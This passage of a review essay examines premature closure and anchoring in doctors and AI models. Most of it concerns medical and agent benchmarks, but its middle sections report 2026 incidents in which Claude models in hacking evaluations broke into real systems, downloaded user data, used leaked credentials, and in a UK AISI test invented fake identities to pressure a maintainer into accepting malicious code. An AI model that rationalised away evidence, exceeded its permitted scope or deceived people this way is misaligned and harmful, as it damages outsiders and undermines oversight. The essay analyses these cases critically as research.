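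The safety prompt for the exam questions told models that they "MUST abstain" unless they were highly confident. It cut Grok 3's wrong choices on MedQA from 75% to 29%, but also made the model less accurate on questions that did have a correct option. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on them. The open-ended version asked models to recommend immediate care for possible emergencies and to say when they lacked information. It helped every model, though all five still failed on most of the provocative queries.

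GPT-5.4 judged the open-ended answers in the main results and also had the lowest failure rate on HealthBench. Claude Opus 4.7, the second judge, largely agreed with GPT-5.4's judgments but was also one of the models tested.

A prompt that urges caution can reduce one error but increase another. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tested whether three models could tell a justified "no" from "unknown". If a complete guest list does not include Anna, she was not invited, but if the list is partial, she may have been. With a plain prompt, all three models were more likely to say "no" when the evidence was incomplete than to say "unknown" when it was complete. Encouraging them to abstain made the first error less common but the second more common.

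### Planting a wrong idea

Other experiments test whether a model adopts a wrong idea it is given. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients suggested a mistaken diagnosis of their own illness. Accuracy fell by 39 percentage points for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo and by 7 to 9 points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Depending on the model, 47% to 81% of the errors matched the patient's suggestion, compared with the third expected if errors were random. The suggestion therefore affected which wrong answers the models gave as well as how often they were wrong.

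All six models in that experiment are now old. Norman's objection to the student experiment also applies here, because a patient's opinion is some evidence.

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the medical facts the same and changing only how the patient tells the story, much as Monick and Zhang did with emergency physicians. In one case, 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia, when the account was in a clinical voice, and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia when it was in what the paper calls a cultural voice. At least five models must therefore have changed their diagnosis because of the wording. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the experiment found no evidence that the wording affected them less. Rewriting the patient's account before the model reasoned about it halved the gap.

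Researchers have been running versions of psychologists' classic numerical test of anchoring on language models for several years. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reviews experiments on models from ChatGPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, in which high and low numbers in the prompt shifted the models' estimates. Changing the prompt did not reliably prevent this effect.

Reasoning for longer doesn't seem to stop models from settling too early either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for several human biases. Only anchoring consistently appeared in the same direction as in humans, and it did not shrink when the models reasoned for longer. Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring slightly on all five questions that tested it, but five questions are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.057).

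Knowledge may give models only limited protection against anchors, or planted numbers. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) found that models with low confidence were susceptible to anchors even when their answers were accurate, while models that were confidently wrong could resist them. Resistance is therefore not always a good sign, because a model that ignores a misleading anchor out of confidence might also ignore a useful correction.

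### Closing an investigation

A single prompt cannot show whether a model would have kept looking. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), models worked through difficult cases in three rounds. One model attributed a patient's illness to an infection in every round and never recognised that a blood disorder had returned. The evaluators called this anchoring, but they collected only five such excerpts, from three models. They also knew the right diagnosis, so hindsight may have affected their judgement, as it affected the physicians' judgement in Zwaan's experiment.

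*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) describes a better test, built from official investigations of accidents and vehicle defects. An agent starts with a few records and neutral titles for the rest. It can request up to 12 items at a time for up to 15 turns. It must then either close the case with a cause or leave it open and name what is missing. The official investigators could not determine the cause in 41 of the 64 main test cases.

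Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right cause in 84% of cases, as graded by another model. It also closed 17 of the 41 cases that the investigators had left open. In one of these, a small plane had lost power on take-off. A test after the crash found a weak cylinder, but the test was unsupervised and the maintenance records were missing. Gemini wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined, but closed the case anyway. It arguably answered a different question by treating the loss of power itself as the cause, which is a milder mistake than inventing an engine fault.

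Bi and colleagues then took the 23 cases with an established cause and removed the evidence that supported it. Gemini still closed 93% of them, compared with 100% when the researchers removed the same number of other items. GPT-6 Sol did much better, closing 35% without the supporting evidence and 83% without the other items. The comparison is biased towards GPT-6 Sol because its own earlier answers determined which items counted as support. Gemini may sometimes have found enough evidence in the rest of the file to justify closing a case, but probably not in nearly every case.

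This experiment also shows that a simple accuracy score can mislead, because some agencies determine the cause in most of their cases and others in few. Giving every case from an agency the same answer, without reading any evidence, would score 83%, averaged over the cases that should close and those that should not, compared with Gemini's 79%.

### Measuring when an agent settles

An agent might commit itself long before it gives a final answer. Mehta and Datta looked for signs of this inside Llama-3.1-70B. They ran the model ten times on each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions about facts in Wikipedia-style documents, with some randomness so that the runs could differ.

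At each step, the researchers recorded part of the model's internal state, a list of 8,192 numbers that the model computes while processing its context. For each question, they averaged the similarity between the step-4 states of every pair of runs. They measured how much the ten runs varied in length by dividing the standard deviation of the number of steps by the mean. This ratio is small when runs have similar lengths, such as 12 and 13 steps, and large when they differ widely, such as 5 and 25.

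Runs varied less on questions where the states at step 4 were more similar. The correlation was −0.35 across the 94 questions with enough data, which means similarity accounts for about 12% of the differences in variability between questions. Mehta and Datta found the same pattern in two other models and, more strongly, on a second set of questions.

Similar internal states at step 4 may reflect what the agents have read rather than a decision they have already made. Runs that retrieve the same documents will have similar internal states and will probably go on to do similar things. Overlap in the text the agents had read predicted variability better than their internal states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta allowed for this overlap, they could no longer detect a link between internal states and variability. The link was also absent on the harder questions, where premature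 closure would be most worrying.

The measure also cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On 21 questions, the agent was nearly always wrong and usually gave the same wrong answer. Its internal states were about as similar on these questions (0.93, where 1 means identical in direction) as on the questions it usually got right (0.90).

Mehta and Datta also tried to make the agent settle. After step 3, they told it to commit to a strategy and added, "Do not change strategies or start over; build on what you have learned." In a second set of runs, they instead added filler text of equal length that told the agent to continue as normal and work at its own pace. A third set continued with no added text.

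| Result | No addition | Filler | Told to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variability in run length | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Similarity of internal states at step 4 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

The instruction to commit reduced variability by 28% compared with filler text telling the agent that there was no hurry. Compared with no added text, the reduction was only 15% and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The filler may have exaggerated the effect, since it could itself have made some runs longer. The filler also made internal states more similar, while the runs became, if anything, more variable. Adding the same text to every run can therefore raise the similarity score without making behaviour steadier.

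Telling the agent to commit did not make it noticeably less accurate, but these questions were unlikely to reveal such harm. Without the instruction, the agent consistently answered 89 of the 100 correctly and had mixed results on only seven. A fairer test would use questions where the first documents are misleading and later ones correct them. Mehta and Datta say they never observed an agent rejecting a correction in their experiments.

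### Do agents get stuck in their own history?

The best-known claim that AI models and agents settle too early comes from *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which gave agents three games with hidden rules. In one, an agent moves around a grid of letters and must work out what each letter does. Landing on an A, for example, earns points when the number of steps so far is divisible by three and loses a point otherwise. Human players did better than all five models.

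After reading the agents' transcripts, Luo and colleagues concluded that one of two root causes was "in-context locking", in which an agent holds on to its first assumptions or habits and fails to adapt. The other was a lack of basic abilities such as reasoning and memory. As statistical evidence of locking, they showed that the word choices of the model GLM-4.5 became more predictable as a game went on. This evidence is weak because an agent that was learning the rules should also become more certain, and one that makes dozens of similar tool calls will produce repetitive text whether or not it can still revise its assumptions.

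The results on stopping early are mixed too. When agents could choose how long to explore, DeepSeek-V3 cut its tool calls in a genetics game from about 71 to 12, and its score rose slightly. Qwen3-235B also stopped much sooner in a game about letter sequences, but its score fell by more than six points. Forcing GLM-4.5 to explore longer did not reliably help. Clearing its history when the context was nearly full, and leaving it to reread its own notes, worked better than letting the history accumulate.

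GLM-4.5 also did badly when the grid game had only one hidden rule, scoring 34% of the available points. Locking may have contributed to the low score, but an agent that struggles to find a single rule has other problems too.

Sinha and colleagues provide firmer evidence that an agent's history can cause errors, because they changed the history and measured the effect. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong totals and checked the answer at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

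Even very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, got worse as the history contained more errors. The versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training by reward may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. The setup also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, and their new reasoning did not refer back to past answers.

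That second explanation matters for agents that work for hours. An agent adding numbers can ignore its past reasoning at each turn, but one debugging a program needs to remember what it has ruled out and why. The experiment also doesn't show that the models had accepted a conclusion and refused to reconsider it, since every sum was easy to check.

A bad early choice can also make an agent fail when its later reasoning is sound. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions by following links between facts. They set traps, first steps that looked best at the time but led away from the answer. Different ways of choosing links did equally well when the researchers forced the right first step, but all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap. Most of this work used Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model. The researchers also designed the traps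 to be damaging, so the result doesn't show how often agents take a bad first step.

Other failures may be more common in long tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents using versions of GPT-5 and Claude. They sorted the failures into seven categories, including false assumptions, and found that planning and memory problems came to dominate as tasks grew longer. The categories overlap, so some planning errors may have started with a false assumption. Even so, an agent that forgets a constraint needs a different remedy from one that has stopped looking for evidence.

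### Agents that change direction

The strongest evidence against agents locking onto an answer early comes from tests in which they search the web for hard-to-find answers. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five models on three sets of difficult questions, then searched the transcripts for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one change of direction in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, a set of web-browsing questions, with an average of 8.5 changes per run, and in 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. These are probably underestimates, since the phrases missed about a quarter of the changes that human readers found.

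However, an agent can change its search without giving up a conclusion. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the question asks for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent has no candidate to abandon when it searches for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with prize-winning pupils, and finally for both together. Giving up a plausible but wrong candidate is harder, and counting phrases does not show how often agents do it.

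Li and colleagues also asked whether signs of uncertainty could reveal a failing run before it ended. They used the agent's stated confidence and several measures of how sure the model was of its next words. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it shows more uncertainty in a randomly chosen failed run than in a randomly chosen successful one, counting a tie as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1.

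No measure had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. At the end, the AUROC for the agent's stated confidence reached 0.85. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to changes of direction, because doubts about a line of search the agent is about to drop reveal little about the run. Confidence did become more informative after the last detected change.

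The agents were also far too confident halfway through their runs, reporting an average confidence of 77% when only 31% of runs succeeded. Asking an agent how sure it is at that point is therefore a poor way to detect that it has settled on a wrong answer. Restarting runs that finished with low confidence, and telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong, gave more correct answers than making it pause and reflect midway, for a similar number of steps.

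Agents changed direction less often on command-line tasks, where their actions can have lasting effects such as changed or new files, than on web searches. Their confidence at the halfway point was also more informative, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78. An agent that has rewritten several files on a false assumption has work to undo, so agents may be less flexible elsewhere than findings from web searches suggest.

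### How close are these tests to diagnosis?

The investigations by Bi and colleagues most resemble a doctor's work, because the evidence arrives in pieces, the agent decides what to ask for, and "not yet known" can be the right answer. In Handler's HealthBench conversations, too, a model could have asked for the information it lacked. Most of the other tests capture only one part of the problem. Those with a planted number measure anchoring, those with a running total measure the effect of past errors, and those that look for similar internal states measure consistency.

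Many of the models are also out of date. Mehta and Datta's Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models have overtaken all five in *UltraHorizon* and all five in Handler's study. In Bi's test, the most current, the gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Sol suggests that results from one model may not apply to another. Progress has also been uneven. Models that reason at length were not misled by their past errors in Sinha's adding task, but longer reasoning did not reduce the influence of planted numbers.

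None of the agent experiments tests what happens when an agent is told something false about its situation and then comes across contrary evidence during a long run. This happened in the security incidents of 2026, when agents attacked real systems after being told they were in a simulation.

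## What happened when agents were told that the real internet was a simulation?

In the first seven months of 2026, four Claude models broke into real computer systems while taking tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had told them in its prompts that they had no internet access. A mistake in setting up the test environment gave them access anyway, and they mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. The fullest account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which includes experiments on the transcripts.

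Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information. The prompts set no limits on where the agent could look. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | How it reached real systems | What it took them for | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
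| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and a fault prevented it from giving up | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | A real company included in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package on a public site, hoping the fictional target would install it | A simulated internet | The session timed out |
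| Internal research model | Its target shut down, and it went looking for it | A sealed replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Opus 4.7 downloaded users' data and deleted an account. Fifteen outside systems installed the package from Mythos 5, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new software. One scanner leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

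Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth, then searched a broader set of 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic selected these runs because they ended badly, so they show what can happen when an agent is told that the real internet is a simulation, but not how often it happens.

### Was it reasonable to believe the prompt?

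An agent that has been told it is offline and then reaches a website has to decide whether the website is fake or the prompt is wrong. Fake is a sensible first guess, because people who design these exercises often include realistic details, so a lifelike page is only weak evidence that the site is real.

The agent's guess that it is in a simulation should weaken as evidence against it builds up. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and the agent then sees a series of results that are each twice as likely on the real internet. If the results were independent, each would halve the odds of a simulation, and after seven the real internet would be slightly more likely. They are not independent, since a good enough simulation would fake all of them, so a careful reasoner might want many more than seven. But Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, which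 gave it many chances to see such results.

The agent did consider early on that the internet might be real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) quotes its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". The agent then dismissed this concern. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as a sign that someone had staged the environment. When security scanners later installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

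To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system at all, the researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the transcript in isolation. They did the same for the internal research model, using only the part of its run where it tried to work out whether the internet was real.

| Reading of the tool results | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent during the run: sign of a real system | 1% | 31% |
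| Agent during the run: sign of a simulation | 72% | 38% |
| Agent during the run: ambiguous | not reported | 24% |
| Agent during the run: took no view | 27% | 7% |
| Separate copies, one result at a time: sign of a real system | 79% | 66% |

The gap for Mythos 5 is very large, but some of it comes from the method. The researchers asked the copies a direct question, whereas the agent was working on its task and often ignored the issue. This difference in method cannot explain most of the gap, because when the agent did say whether the result was real or simulated, it called it simulated about 99% of the time.

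The copies also had not read the prompt. This should matter little if they judged only which way each piece of evidence pointed. A doctor who is sure a patient does not have cancer can still admit that a lump is evidence of it, and an agent that trusts the prompt can still admit that a genuine security certificate is evidence against what the prompt says. But the copies may have answered a slightly different question, whether the system was real, and the prompt is relevant to that. The 78-point gap therefore overstates the bias by an unknown amount.

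The comparison is fairer for the internal research model, which was already investigating on its own whether the internet was simulated. It ran tests and reasoned about the results for roughly 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The evidence was mixed. For example, security certificates matched the real ones, but some replies arrived implausibly fast. In 75% of the researchers' replays of this stretch, the model made the same mistake of deciding that the internet was simulated.

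The two models made different errors. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, which is a clear case of premature closure. The internal research model investigated at length but interpreted the evidence in favour of the answer that let it continue. This is confirmation bias, and telling the model to keep investigating might only have given it more evidence to misinterpret.

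### Fewer admissions as the run went on

The researchers also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The rate was still around 60% a hundred actions later, but it had dropped to about 15% by action 250.

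When an agent's context is nearly full, the software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. After the first compaction, around action 870, admissions fell almost to zero, and they were still that low when the agent published the package some 500 actions later. After the second compaction, around action 1,690, admissions jumped to about 40% and then settled near 30%.

The decline is hard to justify from the evidence, most of which pointed towards a real system when the copies read it. But the agent's repeated statements that everything was simulated had built up in the context. This is what one would expect if an agent treats its earlier conclusions as evidence, although the experiment did not isolate that cause.

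Anthropic does not explain why the two compactions had opposite effects. One summary may have kept the conclusion but dropped the reasons to doubt it, while the other may have dropped the conclusion too, letting the model reconsider. This is a guess based on one transcript with two compactions. Still, the opposite effects mean that clearing an agent's history, which helped GLM-4.5 in *UltraHorizon*, does not reliably correct a false belief.

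The answers are also an imperfect measure of what the model believed. Admissions rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

### Mistaken or reckless?

Perhaps Mythos 5 would have carried out the attack even if it had believed the internet was real, and its talk of simulation was an excuse.

The researchers tested this by resampling, which means rerunning the model from a chosen point in the transcript after editing what it had just seen. One such point was just before the agent committed to publishing the package. In some reruns they added signs that the internet was real, such as details from genuine security certificates, and in others signs that it was fake.

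When the model saw signs that its target was real, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%. The share of reruns in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In one rerun it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless". Similarly, in reruns from an earlier point in the transcript, the model acted roughly 74% to 89% of the time, whichever kind of evidence it saw.

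If the belief in a simulation had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. But a model can write that a target may be real without believing that it is. A model that went from 1% to 20% sure that the target was real would start to mention the possibility but still think a simulation much more likely. When the researchers asked afterwards whether the actions might affect real systems, the share of answers admitting this rose only from 10% to 17%, a difference small enough to be noise.

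Even on that generous reading, the model was reckless. The treatment threshold implies that an agent only 80% sure its target is simulated should hold back, or at least check, because attacking a stranger does far more harm than solving an exercise does good.

Mythos 5 did take harm into account, though. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never made the planned upload. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing instead. A reminder of the task's limits also stopped it in most reruns, if the reminder came immediately before the next step.

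The agent probably went ahead both because it misread the evidence and because it assumed it could continue unless it had proof that the target was real. Correcting only the misreading would have achieved little, since even a much better reading of the evidence would have left some doubt.

Anthropic also looked for signs of hidden doubt inside the model, using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text. At 44 of the 234 points where the agent's reasoning referred to the environment as simulated, the translation suggested that the environment was real. The translations sometimes contain fabricated content, and Anthropic treats this result as inconclusive.

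### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the agent.) The company said the false prompt had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. Its main evidence was that the models had repeatedly written this in their reasoning.

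By September it had withdrawn this claim, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them. The later tests had shown that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it was dismissing, that its answers changed with the supposed audience, and that its actions barely depended on what it wrote about the target. Written reasoning can be a sincere report, a rationalisation or partly each, and reading more of it does not show which.

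According to July's report, the internal research model, the newest of the three then known to be involved, stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. But when the researchers reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off only 5.5% of the time. When they changed the company's name to a fictitious one, the rate fell to zero, so evidence of reality made a small difference. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have needed about 120 more actions to have an even chance of doing so. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model could have gone on for much longer.

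Anthropic's August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still names the false prompt as a contributing cause. It advises testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). This is sensible because an instruction still applies if the agent can reach the internet after all, whereas a false claim leaves the agent to work out what else might be false. But Anthropic did not report rerunning the exercises with a correct statement about internet access, so the size of the prompt's effect is unknown.

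### An agent that knew its target was real

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After spending most of its run attacking the intended target without success, it found a real company with nearly the same name. In its reasoning, it described the website and its users as real. When the researchers asked during the attack whether this was a real operating company, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there.

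When asked what the system was, the model gave the most weight (47%) to the possibility that it belonged to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers. The model had no evidence of an arrangement, only the similar name and the fact that it could reach the site from the exercise. It rarely investigated, and even when the researchers replayed key moments, it questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

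Resampling confirmed that the model's behavior depended on whether it believed it had permission. In unedited reruns, Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the business was years old made no real difference (67%). Adding a banner to the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read, without trying to change data or get past security. A direct note from the operator stopped the interactions altogether.

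The early version of Opus 4.6 behaved similarly. It never called its surroundings simulated, but it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and considered that they might belong to someone else in only 1%. Anthropic is less worried about this case, partly because the agent tried to abandon the task eight times. Anthropic has also studied this case in less depth.

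The prompt misled these models in more than one way. It made a false claim about internet access, and it also described an exercise without setting any limits, which made it easy to assume that everything within reach was a fair target. A warning that the internet was real would have corrected Mythos 5's stated belief, but it would have given Opus 4.7 no new information.

### A test with the internet switched on

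A separate incident suggests that this kind of failure can happen without a false claim about internet access. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, ran a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

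In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

The institute says that in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the exercise had no solution within the rules, but it does not list a false statement about the internet among the causes. As in three of Anthropic's four incidents, an agent that could not reach its goal by the intended route looked for another. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, in *AI agents went rogue again*, that the cases arose from different failures but shared a lack of monitoring.

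Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this label explained the attack. They took the transcript up to the point where the agent was about to submit the code and had the model summarise it. The summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which shows how a guess can come to look like a fact when an agent condenses its own history. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the agent continue with simulated tools.

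With about four clarifications, Mythos 5, when asked, usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 reruns. Preparing an attack counted as continuing, even if the model didn't carry it out. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 reruns.

Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. The size of this mismatch between what they said and what they did depended on how the researchers worded the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, all Claude models.

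The questions and the attacks took place in separate reruns, which may help explain the mismatch. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. An agent may answer correctly when asked about an issue but never raise it on its own, much as the doctors and students in Brooks's experiment overlooked visible signs whose meaning they knew.

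These results look worse than Anthropic's, where one unambiguous line always stopped the planned upload. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic intervened before the agent had committed itself, whereas the UK agent was about to submit code it had already prepared. Placement may also have mattered, since the UK clarifications were inside a long summary, next to the plan they contradicted. Neither team tested these explanations directly.

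Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though such files are just as common in projects run by people. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. It also treated agreement between independent sources about the date as a sign of a well-made simulation, so both consistent and inconsistent evidence led it to the same conclusion.

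All the bad arguments the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, and they take this as a sign of motivated reasoning. They knew whether the maintainer was real when they judged the arguments, so hindsight may have biased them, as it may have biased the reviews of medical errors. This is less of a concern here, because whether an argument is circular doesn't depend on whether its conclusion is true.

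### Would newer models do the same?

Both organisations then built simulated exercises to see how other models would behave. Anthropic used exercises that could not be solved within the stated limits and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Its rates come from 150 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 scenarios, repeated several times, and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

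| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code (UK AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst in both sets of results. The absolute rates are much less informative, as the figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 show. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions and used an AI model to run the exercises and provoke bad behaviour. UK AISI's figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because that model often ran out of context before the exercise ended.

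Unlike the original incidents, the replications really were simulations, so a run in which an agent correctly spots the simulation and then attacks cannot show that it would mistake the real internet for one. In every Anthropic run with a severely harmful action, the model had said that its surroundings were fake in some way. In 76% of such runs by Mythos 5, it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of the UK runs, but it correctly said in 89% of them that its tool results were fabricated.

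Better behaviour is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of the UK runs. Newer Claude models raised the possibility much more often, and may have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the improvement. The rates alone do not show which explanation is right.

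Nearly all the evidence on these incidents comes from the company that built the models or the institute that ran the test, and both relied on AI models to grade the results. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend. Järviniemi and colleagues say that UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

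## Does training help, and should it teach biases or the subject itself?

Teaching doctors about biases makes them more confident in discussing biases, but little good evidence shows that it improves their diagnoses. Teaching them which findings distinguish similar diseases looks more promising, though the main experiment is small. AI developers can also reward a model for behaving differently without teaching it anything about its errors.

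### Teaching doctors to catch themselves

Pat Croskerry, who argues that biases cause many diagnostic errors, set out the best-known approach in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). He proposed teaching clinicians to watch their own thinking and interrupt it when it is likely to go wrong. A cognitive forcing strategy is a rule that makes the clinician consider an alternative before moving on. For example, a doctor who finds one fracture on an X-ray might make a habit of looking for a second. Croskerry hoped this training would "inoculate" clinicians against diagnostic errors.

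Teaching doctors about biases works only if many steps succeed. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes a series of stages in which doctors learn that biases affect them, detect one, decide to change, adopt a strategy and keep using it. Doctors also need to know the direction and strength of the bias, and even then they may be unable to correct their judgement. A forcing strategy works only if the doctor remembers it when the diagnosis seems obvious. By contrast, a hospital that removes concentrated potassium from its wards makes one dangerous mistake impossible without relying on anyone's self-awareness.

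*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) tested the training on 191 final-year medical students in Canada. A group of 145 attended a 90-minute seminar, where they practised on cases and received feedback, while the other 46 had the time for private study. The seminar covered search satisficing, a form of premature closure in which a doctor finds one problem and stops looking for others. It also covered availability bias, which means favouring a diagnosis because it comes to mind easily. More than three weeks later, the students took an exam that included six cases designed to test what they had learned.

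| Result | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Found it, among those who looked | 54% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Gave the uncommon but correct diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In both groups, students more often named a nonexistent second diagnosis than looked for a real one. They were willing to keep looking but could not tell which cases had a second diagnosis.

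The trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Students were also not randomly assigned to the training, which went to the first eight groups to take the course but not the next three. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors, who rely more on quick recognition, might gain more than novices. Norman, who took part in the trial, wrote in 2026 that there was still little evidence that teaching people to recognise specific biases reduces diagnostic errors.

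Some results are more favourable. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who learned about biases and ways to counter them made fewer errors than a comparison group on written cases about bipolar disorder in children. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* reports a non-randomised study by Chew and colleagues in which final-year students who had learned about biases did better than a control group on five cases. In both studies, the researchers built particular biases into the cases. The results suggest that people can apply such lessons to cases that call for them, but they are not evidence that people make fewer mistakes with ordinary patients.

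### More confident, but more accurate?

Many evaluations of bias training do not test diagnosis. In *The Misdiagnosis Tracker* (Mutlak, Saqer and colleagues, 2025), 65 medical students spent six weeks analysing 20 diagnostic errors. Their average self-ratings on a five-point scale rose from 2.9 to 4.5 for awareness of bias and from 3.0 to 4.4 for confidence in their diagnostic reasoning. The study had no control group and did not measure whether the students diagnosed new cases more accurately.

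Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, reports similar gains from a 30-minute lecture to 14 new residents. The number who said they had good or extensive knowledge of biases rose from five to 12, and all 14 said they were likely to change their practice. Learning a list of biases in half an hour does not show that anyone will recognise one in their own thinking on a busy shift.

The ability to name biases is not a much better measure of success. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, all 24 residents who presented a case to colleagues identified biases in it, averaging 3.7 per case. But they were looking back on their cases, and Zwaan and colleagues found that hindsight makes people report more biases.

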